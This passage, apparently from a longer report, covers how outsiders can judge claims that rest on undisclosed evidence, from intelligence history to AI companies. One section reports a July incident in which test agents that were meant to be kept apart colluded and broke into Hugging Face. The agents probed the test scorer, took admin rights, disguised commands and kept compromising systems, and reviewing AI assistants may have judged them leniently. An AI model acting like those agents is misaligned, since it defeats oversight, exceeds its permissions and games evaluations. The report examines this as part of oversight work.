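A second witness can make a large difference. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) gives the formula for several witnesses who are independent of each other except that the truth influences all their reports. In odds, a prior of 20 per cent is 1 to 4. In the second version of the example, a report is six times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false (a likelihood ratio of 6). The first report therefore multiplies the odds by six, to 6 to 4, or 60 per cent. A second independent report multiplies them by six again, to 36 to 4, or 90 per cent. If the second witness denies the claim instead, belief drops from 60 to 40 per cent.

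Colleagues who cite the same result are not independent witnesses. Suppose three researchers at a company say its new model is dangerous, and all rely on the same internal test. A listener who is 60 per cent confident after hearing the first should stay at 60 per cent after hearing the other two, because if the test was faulty, all three are wrong. Three independent witnesses would have raised the listener's confidence to 98 per cent.

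Goldman illustrates the general point with a guru and his followers. A follower who believes whatever the guru believes will agree with him whether the guru is right or wrong, so the agreement is no evidence that the guru is right. The same is true of a follower who adopts only 40 per cent of the guru's opinions, if the follower is as likely to adopt a false opinion as a true one. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector".

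Newport mistakenly counted one result as two while arguing for scepticism. He reported that the head of the AI company Hugging Face had run the flaws Anthropic had showcased through small models, and then listed Fort's experiment at AISLE as a further finding. One of his readers replied that the Hugging Face executive was only quoting Fort's experiment.

A person counts as a second witness only if they had some chance of noticing that the first was wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second person may have separate evidence, such as another experiment, or may start from the first person's reasons, look for objections the first missed, and agree only after finding that those objections fail. METR's review of Anthropic was mostly of the second kind. METR's researchers did their own analysis and could have rejected the company's conclusions, but they used the company's data,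 so any error in it could have affected both.

Claveau describes a similar idea in Bovens and Hartmann's work, that pieces of evidence are varied to the extent that they do not share reasons for being unreliable. The agencies that forecast the Soviet missile force had different budget interests but relied on much the same few dozen test flights, which they all misread. Their agreement that the force would be large was therefore only slightly stronger evidence than one agency's opinion. The seismologists' evidence on Soviet tests was much more varied, because heat deep under Nevada distorted P waves but hardly affected surface waves.

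Counting how many insiders take each side is a poor way to settle a dispute among them. Goldman notes that a small group of reliable and independent people can outweigh a larger group who all follow the same leaders.

### What a novice can still judge

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise, their interests, and their track records. Secrecy weakens some of these much more than others.

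Secrecy weakens arguments more than the other evidence an outsider can use to judge experts. A novice who cannot follow a technical debate may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman treats this as an inconclusive sign that the first expert knows more. The sign is nearly useless when a speaker can decline to answer on grounds of secrecy, as Woodruff did when a newspaper asked him which of Teller's statements were wrong. Outsiders can still check the public parts of an argument, such as the arithmetic on Minuteman survival.

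Agreement from other experts is useful if outsiders can learn of it and judge how independent those experts are. Officials tend to announce agreement and keep dissent in classified footnotes. The public learned only from a leak that the intelligence agencies had unanimously rejected part of Laird's case in 1969.

Outsiders can still see a person's academic degrees and senior posts, which show that the person is generally competent. A security clearance shows that officials trusted someone to keep secrets, not that they interpret secret evidence well. An appraisal of the particular claim is much more useful, but it has to come from someone who has seen the evidence.

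Secrecy least affects what outsiders can learn about a speaker's interests, since they usually know who pays the speaker and what the speaker wants. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have chosen to study drugs that already looked promising, so bias may not explain the whole difference, but a reader who ignored the sponsor would have missed something important. Knowing about interests helps less when both sides have them, and a bias shared by a whole field is hard for a novice to detect.

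Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. In 2000 an ordinary person could not check a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others do not. Secrecy can delay the check for decades, and the speaker may have retired by then. The track record also has to cover the kind of question at issue. The CIA was badly wrong about the number of Soviet missiles in 1961, right about the SS-9's warheads in 1969, and wrong about arms shipments through Cambodia in the same period.

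An outsider often needs only a rough probability to decide what to do next, and can usually estimate one from the experts' interests and track records. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman, argues that novices cannot reliably settle which expert to believe. This may well be true of hard cases in which both experts are competent and sincere.

### What silence suggests

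Outsiders can sometimes learn from the fact that a speaker has withheld evidence. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost. A sensible customer will wonder about the charts he did not bring. In 1981 the economists Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each showed that this suspicion can force a seller to reveal everything.

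Suppose companies hold evidence whose strength runs from 1 to 10, with every score equally common. They can show it or hide it but cannot fake it, and showing it carries no penalty.

1. If every company stays silent, listeners assume the average, 5.5. Companies with scores from 6 to 10 do better by showing their evidence.
2. The silent companies now have scores from 1 to 5, with an average of 3. Those with 4 and 5 show theirs.
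3. The average among the rest is 2, so the company with 3 shows its evidence, and then the company with 2 does the same.
4. Only companies with a score of 1 stay silent, and listeners who hear nothing correctly assume the worst.

The result changes if disclosing evidence harms the company. Suppose the harm is equivalent to losing three points. Companies with scores of 8, 9 and 10 will still disclose, but one with a score of 7 gains nothing by doing so. A silent company could now have any score from 1 to 7, and listeners should assume about 4. If the harm is equivalent to losing five points, nobody discloses anything and listeners learn nothing from silence. The argument also weakens if listeners are unsure whether the speaker has any evidence, because a speaker hiding bad evidence then looks the same as one who has none.

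Governments and companies often do have strong reasons to withhold evidence. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communication, says the risks of releasing intelligence include exposing sources and methods and letting adversaries adapt. In April, Anthropic could not describe thousands of unpatched flaws without helping attackers, so the lack of descriptions was only very weak evidence that the flaws did not exist.

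An outsider can judge the secrecy around a particular item by how much harm disclosing it would do. A false-positive rate for Mythos Preview would not have helped attackers, so its absence deserved more suspicion than the missing descriptions of flaws did. The American government's refusal to release the yields of six Soviet explosions also deserved suspicion, because Moscow knew its own yields and the usual reason for secrecy hardly applied. The harm can also shrink over time, so a company that still won't describe a flaw after users have installed the patch needs a new reason.

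### How people weigh secrets

People do not seem to reason this carefully about secrets. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on American foreign policy. In the first, people making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave secret information more weight than public information.

The second experiment used two real government papers from 1995 about whether the United States should stop Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the State Department's paper favoured intervening and the National Security Council's paper opposed it. The researchers told some participants that the first paper had been classified and others that the second had. On average, people judged the information better when they thought it had been secret.

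In the third experiment, everyone read the same 1978 memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier, 2013) quotes the researchers' account, in which participants who believed the memo had been secret found it more useful, important and accurate, and thought the council's decisions wiser. *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, the researchers' piece in The New York Times, describes the secrecy heuristic as a rule of thumb for judging national security information.

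This preference is sometimes reasonable. Some of Schneier's readers argued that officials may write more frankly for each other than for the public, and that a secret paper can draw on secret sources as well as public ones. Another reader noted that the researchers chose obscure subjects so that participants would have no settled views, so the effect may be weaker on familiar subjects.

The participants could also read the documents, which put them in a better position than the audience for an appeal to undisclosed evidence. The point about frankness does not apply to a speech like Gilpatric's, which officials prepared for the public. But people may trust officials more even when they see no document. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) describes two survey experiments, with nationally representative samples, in which messages from anonymous officials increased support for a government's covert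 action more than messages that named their source, apparently because people inferred that the action was succeeding.

Professionals have a similar habit. American intelligence agencies strongly prefer classified information to open sources, sometimes at the expense of accuracy, according to a publication from their own university (National Intelligence University, 2023).

Secrecy can also make people suspicious. In *Classified or Coverup?*, Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues recruited 2,524 people online for a study about TWA Flight 800, an airliner that exploded near New York in 1996. Investigators blamed the fuel tank, but a conspiracy theory blames a US Navy missile. One group read official documents that supported the investigators. Another read the same text with black boxes added over blank spaces, as if a censor had removed something. A control group read old recipes.

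| What participants read | Average belief in the conspiracy (1 to 6) | Share who leaned towards the conspiracy |
|---|---|---|
| Documents without black boxes | 2.32 | 18% |
| Documents with black boxes | 2.52 | 24% |
| Recipes | 2.60 | 26% |

The black boxes raised belief by 0.15 standard deviations compared with the clean documents, a small effect. They mostly cancelled the reassurance that the documents would otherwise have given, and did not make people more suspicious than the recipe readers. In a second experiment, Nyhan and colleagues told participants that the government had removed details to protect aviation safety and national security. People who saw the black boxes were still more suspicious than those who saw clean documents, but both groups were less suspicious than the controls.

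These experiments tested one old conspiracy theory on volunteers who did not represent the American population, and the boxes hid no text. The researchers expect real redactions to have a larger effect, but they did not test this.

The two sets of results are compatible. In the first, people saw a complete document that had once been secret, while in the second they saw that someone was still withholding information. In both, the content was the same and only the signs of secrecy changed people's opinions. A listener should try to set aside that reaction, whether respect or suspicion, and judge the speaker's access and incentives.

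### The seven cases compared

The table compares the seven cases on four points that an outsider could often have found out at the time or soon afterwards.

| Case | Incentive | Agreement among people with access | What outsiders could observe | Date for disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap | Air Force budgets and Democratic votes; a smaller budget for Eisenhower | Forecasts all high, but far apart | Very little | None |
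| Soviet first-strike plans | Safeguard needed a threat to Minuteman | Agencies rejected Laird's certainty | The arithmetic, but not Soviet aims | None |
| X-ray laser | Money and prestige for the laboratory | Livermore's own scientists disagreed | Whether a weapon ever appeared | None |
| Soviet test-ban violations | A reason to resist further limits on testing | Weapons scientists and officials disagreed | Seismic waves from every large test | None |
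| Secret reasons for short AI timelines | Donations and recruits, against pressure to sound moderate | Unknown, with disagreement inside MIRI | Public AI progress, over many years | None |
| Mythos Preview's software flaws | Sales and reputation | Hired firms accepted 94% of the findings they reviewed; curl's team accepted one in five | Patches and public catalogue entries | Within 135 days of each report |
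| Faster AI research at Anthropic | A share offering, against the risk of scrutiny | METR found an acceleration, but its staff disagreed about interpretation | Later models and their test scores | None for the deleted evidence |

Every speaker had something to gain, so motive does not separate the good claims from the bad ones. The last three columns are more useful. Anthropic's claim about software flaws deserved more belief than most, because maintainers could contradict it within weeks and the company had set a deadline for revealing the material it had hashed. The rumours about AI timelines deserved little belief, because nobody knew who agreed with whom or why, and the test was many years away.

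The observable consequences were useful even when incomplete. Seismic waves were enough to discredit the most alarming claims about Soviet tests, though not to rule out small breaches. Outsiders had nothing comparable for judging the missile gap in 1960, when the best evidence against it was secret.

Counting how many of the seven claims failed would not give a sound value for r in the witness model. Historians remember the missile gap because it was wrong and had large consequences. They pay much less attention to an official who cites secret evidence for a claim that soon proves true. Claims whose evidence never became public cannot be scored, and nobody knows whether they would raise or lower the average.

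A recent example outside the seven shows how easily the choice of cases can mislead. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American and British agencies bluntly warned of Russian intentions. Rovner (2022), in *Intelligence and War*, recalls that they also released details of suspected Russian efforts to manufacture a pretext. Listeners who dismissed the warnings because of earlier intelligence failures were wrong. Adding this case to the list would make officials look more reliable, but it wouldn't make the list more representative.

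The cases are more useful for learning how claims based on undisclosed evidence go wrong than for estimating how often they do. They show, for instance, that honest people with access to the evidence can misread it together. To estimate how often such claims are wrong, an outsider would need a list of them drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes.

### Acting on a claim without believing it

A claim may be worth acting on even if it is too weak to believe. Suppose a software company thinks a warning about its product has a 10 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, attackers will cause a $1 million loss. An extra security review would cost $20,000 and halve the chance of that loss. The expected saving is 0.1 × 0.5 × $1,000,000, or $50,000, which is more than the review costs, so the company should pay for it.

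This reasoning is easy to abuse, because a speaker can justify almost any expense by describing a bigger disaster. Garwin warned against this in the Safeguard dispute with his comparison to insurance. The precaution has to be cheap compared with the expected loss, and preferably useful even when the warning is wrong. Reviewing and patching software meets that test, but Safeguard did not if Garwin was right about its limits. Some precautions also create new dangers. For example, a rival may take a rapid military build-up as preparation for an attack.

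Asking for an inspection usually requires even less belief. Suppose a listener thinks a company's claim is 36 per cent likely to be true after hearing its report, and an outside reviewer then examines the evidence. The listener thinks the reviewer is 90 per cent likely to be reliable and, if unreliable, as likely to confirm the claim as to deny it. A confirmation would raise the listener's belief to 91 per cent, and a denial would lower it to 3 per cent. Either answer could change an expensive decision, and the inspection may cost very little by comparison. If the company refuses an inspection that would be cheap and safe, the refusal is a reason to doubt the claim.

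## How claims can be checked without publishing the secret

A company can make a claim checkable by letting an outsider inspect its evidence. It can also publish a result that anyone can test while keeping the method private, prove one fact about a secret object, or bet money on a dated forecast. The law can require it to report to a regulator. These methods reveal different things to different people, and the company can exploit whatever stays hidden.

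### Results that anyone can test

In September 2026 OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems in mathematics, but did not say which ones. Mathematicians complained that they could not verify the claim. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. It still did not disclose the model's name or the prompts, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

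Mathematics suits this kind of release because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. Readers can check the proof without seeing the model that produced it, just as seismologists could measure Soviet nuclear tests without seeing the bombs.

Some of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A program checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If it accepts the proof, readers do not have to worry about mistakes in the reasoning.

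They do have to check that the theorem in the Lean file is the one in the announcement. Suppose somebody claims to have proved that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous unsolved problem. If the file's definition of "prime" accidentally includes every odd number, the proof is easy, because every even number is 1 plus another odd number. The computer would accept the proof, but the original problem would still be unsolved. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post, mentions other things to look for, such as a convenient extra axiom or a gap in the proof.

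Both kinds of doubt have arisen over OpenAI's best-known results. On 8 September it released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a $1 million prize question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge University later found that the Lean proof did not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says the model may have produced two different proofs. If so, the proof the computer checked was not the one mathematicians were struggling to follow.

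The second case concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists in the mathematical sense, which is part of another prize problem. It gave the 1,147-page proof to five physicists, who said they wanted to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it. They later published the Lean code and an assessment. Peter Woit of Columbia University argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proved less than the company had claimed, because the official description of the problem excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless it comes with further results. Woit is plainly hostile to the announcement, but he quotes the official passage, so readers can compare it with the theorem.

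Woit also noted that within hours of the code's release, other people were using AI to turn it into readable explanations. A Lean proof reveals the argument but almost nothing about the model that found it. This works very well for outsiders who only want to know whether the theorem is true.

### Manuscripts without a computer check

Only about 42 per cent of the main results in the October release had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The others needed human referees, and some soon turned out to be wrong. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error in one paper also invalidated two others that relied on that paper. OpenAI revised 14 other papers, some to repair a proof and one to correct a citation.

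The withdrawals show that outsiders can catch errors when they have the full text. They can't be used to estimate an error rate, because nobody had read most of the manuscripts carefully within a day. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Others found some papers hard to read at all. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes a mathematician at New York University who called some of the writing AI slop and said he would probably have deleted it if a stranger had emailed it to him.

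Publishing everything at once can make a claim harder to assess. Referees have limited time, and a company can get weeks of favourable headlines before they finish. A computer check helps, but Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians, recommended that it supplement existing practice. Somebody still has to decide whether a result is new and whether it matters.

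### The problems the model failed to solve

A correct proof shows that the model, perhaps with help, succeeded once, but not how often it fails. This problem was clearer in August, when OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented what it called a selection of results from an unreleased model. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI said each solution cost under $2,000, but did not say how many problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

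OpenAI disclosed more in October. It said that it had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive service for individuals. The model's success rate can't be found by dividing 372 by 4,000, which gives about 9 per cent, because one group of papers can answer several problems and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough.

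The total time the model spent is also uncertain. If it spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each published group of results. But the failures may have taken more or less time than the successes, and outsiders have only OpenAI's word for either figure.

A week before OpenAI's release, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), asked AI companies to publish the model's name, the prompts, the time and estimated cost, and whether a computer had checked each proof. It also asked them to say how they chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty the model had failed to solve. AGMAI's nine members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. OpenAI met some of these requests by publishing compute estimates, the number of problems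 attempted, and summaries of the model's reasoning for 10 of the 372 groups.

Sutherland wanted OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems too, so that others could see whether the model had failed on easy questions or only on very hard ones. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had come up with some of the questions itself, because they were so specific. A model that can choose its own questions may choose ones it is close to answering, which is less impressive than solving a problem somebody else set.

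If outsiders choose the problems first, a company that publishes only its successes also reveals how many failures it has left out. OpenAI had already taken part in such a test, First Proof, in which experts set ten research-level questions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that the company ran an internal model on all ten and shared its attempts. But ten questions are a small sample, and OpenAI acknowledged that experts would have to review the answers.

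### Six days inside OpenAI

Most claims about AI safety are harder to check than a proof. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face could describe the attack, but only OpenAI had records of its agents' reasoning and their messages to each other.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research examine those records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. These agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

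The researchers were there with OpenAI's agreement. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled ones METR had proposed in an earlier post, and the other came from OpenAI. OpenAI also set the period the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July.

Under the agreed scope, the researchers did not investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. OpenAI said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July, but both matters were also outside the scope.

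### What METR saw and could publish

At first the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A company could mislead reviewers without forging anything if it chose its search terms badly. After the researchers pointed out this gap in a draft, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much broader collection, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and the contents of the main message board. They also talked to nine OpenAI researchers.

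METR then tested whether the collection was complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that the agents in the collection were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. This kind of check is much better than accepting a company's assurance that it has handed over everything, and other reviewers could easily copy it.

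OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed METR to quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, so the researchers paraphrased others. But they stated at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, so readers knew how much the cuts mattered. METR could not give readers the same assurance after Anthropic's cuts in November.

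The researchers could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had obtained administrator rights on the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any important way, but could not rule it out. Agents had also disguised some of their commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, so those transcripts were unreliable in places.

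Nobody could read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so the researchers gave much of the work to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had run about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR found that its AI assistants made mistakes and often judged the agents they were investigating too leniently, and it could not rule out that they had lied. An outsider who trusts the report is therefore trusting three people and, to some extent, a model they were investigating.

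METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting reviewers in future. It said these considerations affected judgement calls during drafting and editing, but it stood by its conclusions. A reviewer with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

The agreement did allow blunt opinions. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot". According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has also said that investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour if an investigation is to be thorough. In August METR could more or less read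 complete transcripts and interview staff, but it could not run every model involved or search the training data.

### Advisers and embedded evaluators

Companies can also consult respected outsiders without asking them to verify a claim, and it is easy to mistake this consultation for verification. AGMAI advised OpenAI on how to release its mathematics, but has not endorsed the results. OpenAI had approached some of the group's members about setting up an advisory board, and they formed an independent group instead. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, says that members receive no money from the work and accept no limits on what they say in public, apart from a duty of confidentiality. These terms are good evidence that the members give honest advice, but not that any particular theorem is true.

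In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies should have embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with continuing access. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could notice a problem that nobody thought to include in a list of seven questions. They would also have time to learn how the company keeps its records and which ones are missing.

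METR's review of Anthropic, which ran from August to October, gives some idea of how embedding evaluators might work, but it began a month before the pledge and had a fixed end. Anthropic could also cut material from the published report. For embedded evaluators to be much better than invited ones, someone other than the company would need to choose them, or at least be able to stop the company from dismissing them. They would also need the right to publish a conclusion the company disliked, even if they had to leave out the supporting evidence. Evaluators who share an office with the company's staff for years may still come to share their assumptions, as Ellsberg did at RAND.

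A smaller step is to let reviewers compare the full and redacted versions of a company's risk report. They can then tell the public whether the missing passages support the conclusion, contradict it, or hardly matter. METR did part of this in its review of Anthropic's February report. Such a review can catch weak reasoning and misleading redactions, but it can't catch evidence that the company left out of both versions. Reviewers therefore need to be able to ask for documents that the report doesn't mention.

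Choosing the reviewers is still difficult, as it was with the arbiter Taylor proposed. It helps if they have disagreed with the company before. It also helps if the report names them, describes their access and lists what they could not confirm, as METR's August report does.

### A warhead inspection that reveals nothing

Reviewers with access have to learn the secret before they can vouch for a claim based on it. In nuclear disarmament, an inspector may need to confirm that an object awaiting destruction is a real warhead, but the country that owns it cannot let a foreign inspector learn how it works.

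One approach is to build a machine that measures the warhead and displays only a green or a red light, with an information barrier to keep the measurements from the inspector. Both sides have reason to distrust this machine, since the owner could have rigged the light and the machine could leak the measurements. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed an inspection that depends far less on the barrier because the instruments never record the secret.

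The idea comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) trace it to work by Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff in the 1980s. The warhead version compares the object with a reference warhead that the inspector already has good reason to think is genuine, perhaps because the inspector picked it at random from a deployed missile.

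1. The owner secretly loads two sets of neutron detectors with starting counts. These form a "negative" of the reference warhead's image, high where few neutrons will get through and low where many will.
2. The inspector decides at random which set to put behind the reference warhead and which to put behind the object under test.
3. A machine fires neutrons through both, and the detectors add the neutrons that arrive to the starting counts.
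4. The inspector reads the totals. If both objects match the negative, every detector shows the same number.

Glaser (2015) uses a total of 5,000 in his simulations. The table works through an invented example with three detectors.

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting count (secret) | 4,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Neutrons through a genuine warhead (secret) | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
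| Total behind a genuine warhead | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Neutrons through a fake | 1,000 | 2,400 | 2,000 |
| Total behind the fake | 5,000 | 4,400 | 5,000 |

A warhead of a completely different design would also give 5,000 everywhere if its owner loaded the right negative. The inspector therefore learns from the totals that the objects match, but not what they look like. Testing a fake does reveal something, because the low reading on the second detector shows where the fake differs, but this affects only an owner who is cheating.

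Real counts vary by chance. With an average of 5,000, the typical variation is the square root of 5,000, or about 71. The fake's count is 600 short at one detector, more than eight times the typical variation, so an inspector would not attribute it to chance. A change of only 50 in the count would usually escape notice. The starting counts have to vary randomly in the same way, because otherwise the amount of variation in the totals would reveal how many neutrons had come through.

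A dishonest owner might try to hide the fake by giving it its own negative, with starting counts of 4,000, 2,600 and 3,000. If the inspector put that set behind the fake, the totals would all be 5,000. If the inspector put it behind the reference warhead, the second detector would show 5,600. The owner has to load the detectors before knowing the inspector's choice, so the trick fails half the time. The chance of it succeeding five times in a row is 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent, so Glaser gives the inspector 95 per cent confidence after five rounds.

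The method cannot show that the reference is genuine. If the owner substitutes a fake reference and a matching fake object, both will pass. The method also works only if the inspector chooses at random and neither side tampers with the detectors between loading and reading.

Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* describes a later experiment in which Sébastien Philippe and colleagues successfully compared objects without revealing sensitive information about them. To use this method on real warheads, governments would still have to agree on where the reference warhead comes from and who guards it.

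### Whether AI has an equivalent

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), who proposed the technique in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, wrote that it might also allow comparisons of other confidential data without anyone measuring the data first. Cryptographers can already do something similar for AI by proving that a particular hidden model gave a particular answer, without revealing the numbers inside the model. For large models, though, producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer.

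Such proofs would be useful for some narrow questions. A company could prove that the model it sells is the one a reviewer tested. Like the warhead inspection, this compares an item with a reference. A company could also prove that a hidden model got a certain score on a fixed set of questions. Such a proof would have settled whether Anthropic ran the model it said it ran, but few people doubted that.

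AI evaluation has no working equivalent of the warhead inspection for the claims that are in dispute. Nobody has a reference model that is known to be safe, so an inspector cannot prove that a new model matches one. A claim that AI has doubled the pace of research at a company depends on judgements about which work counts and what would have happened without AI, and those judgements cannot be calculated from the model's weights. A cryptographic proof would also confirm the result of a badly designed test as readily as that of a good one.

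One part of the scheme transfers easily. The owner has to commit to the starting counts before the inspector makes a random choice, and a company could commit to its evidence in the same way. Anthropic has published hashes for thousands of software flaws that it will not yet describe. A reviewer could pick 50 of them at random and ask to see those reports in confidence. If a tenth of the reports were worthless, the chance that all 50 were good would be about half of 1 per cent. With only 20 picks, it would be about 12 per cent. The reviewer would learn 50 secrets instead of thousands, and the company would not know in advance which 50 to prepare.

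### Forecasts and bets

A speaker who will not reveal evidence can still say what will happen and when. For example, Legg publicly gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028, so people can judge him later without knowing his reasons. His forecast is also precise, whereas someone who says that AGI may come "soon" can claim to have been right in almost any year.

Someone who bets on a claim loses money if it is wrong. Suppose an AI researcher says privately that a result has a 60 per cent chance of appearing by the end of next year, and a sceptic offers an even bet of $1,000. A researcher who believes that estimate would expect to gain $200 on average, while one who secretly thought the chance was 30 per cent would expect to lose $400. Refusing the bet proves little, since many people dislike gambling or have promised an employer not to trade on what they know. Accepting it is better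 evidence, provided the stake matters to the person; losing $1,000 might not deter an executive whose forecast helps to raise a billion dollars.

Someone other than the forecaster also has to set the wording. OpenAI both defined its "automated research intern" and decided that it had built one. A forecast of a score on a public test run by an outsider would have left less room for a generous interpretation. Companies could also seal forecasts of their next models' scores and open them when the models are released. A few years of such forecasts would show whether insiders can see further ahead than well-informed outsiders, which Shlegeris could only estimate.

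This treatment suits claims about timing, because the date eventually arrives, but not claims about rare catastrophes. Suppose one expert puts the risk of a disaster at 1 per cent a year and another puts it at 0.01 per cent. The first estimate implies about a 90 per cent chance of ten years without a disaster, and the second implies a 99.9 per cent chance. Although the estimates differ by a factor of 100, ten years without a disaster would raise the odds in favour of the second expert by a factor of only about 1.1.

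Betting money adds another problem, because nobody can collect winnings after the end of the world. People have tried to solve this by paying in advance. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, which Yudkowsky can spend before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030.

Ignoring interest, accepting those terms makes financial sense only for someone who puts the chance of disaster above 50 per cent. But $100 invested for 13 years at 3 per cent above inflation would grow to about $147, which lowers the break-even probability to roughly 27 per cent. Someone who badly needed cash might accept at a lower probability still. The bet shows that Yudkowsky took the danger seriously, but gives only a rough indication of how seriously. If AI has not ended the world by 2030, that will be strong evidence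 against the view of anyone who was nearly certain that it would, but very weak evidence against an estimate of 1 per cent.

People who fear a rare disaster can still forecast the events they think would come before it. They might predict that, within a year, a model will pass a certain test of hacking skill or a company will report an agent escaping its controls. Correct predictions would show that they understand the trend, but listeners should still want an argument that it ends in catastrophe.

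### What the law makes companies report

The methods described so far work only if the speaker agrees to take part. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some disclosure mandatory. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, a summary of their risk assessments.

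The law requires developers to send the more sensitive information to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days and, normally every three months, send a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The public cannot get these reports through California's public records law, but from 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary with the details combined and the names removed. The public will therefore learn roughly how many incidents there were, but probably not which company had them or how strong the evidence was.

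SB 53 lets companies cut trade secrets and security details from what they publish. They must describe the nature of the cuts and the reason for them, as far as they can without revealing what the cuts protect, and keep the full text for five years. A state investigator can then check whether a deletion concealed a dangerous model or only an embarrassing one. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a company's models, unless the company made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for the largest companies, but a public finding that a chief executive had misled people about a catastrophic risk could cost a company much more.

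SB 53 does not require an outside audit. A company can satisfy the reporting rules with its own assessment, and the emergency office will learn of an omission only if somebody reports it. An audit requirement would have someone outside the company examine the evidence, though the difficulties METR met would remain. The law would have to specify who chooses the auditor, who pays and how much of the report the public can read.

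New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office within the state's financial regulator. That is much less time than California allows. Fast reporting helps officials who may have to respond, but it also means the first account will often be incomplete, as OpenAI's understanding of the Hugging Face attack was for weeks.

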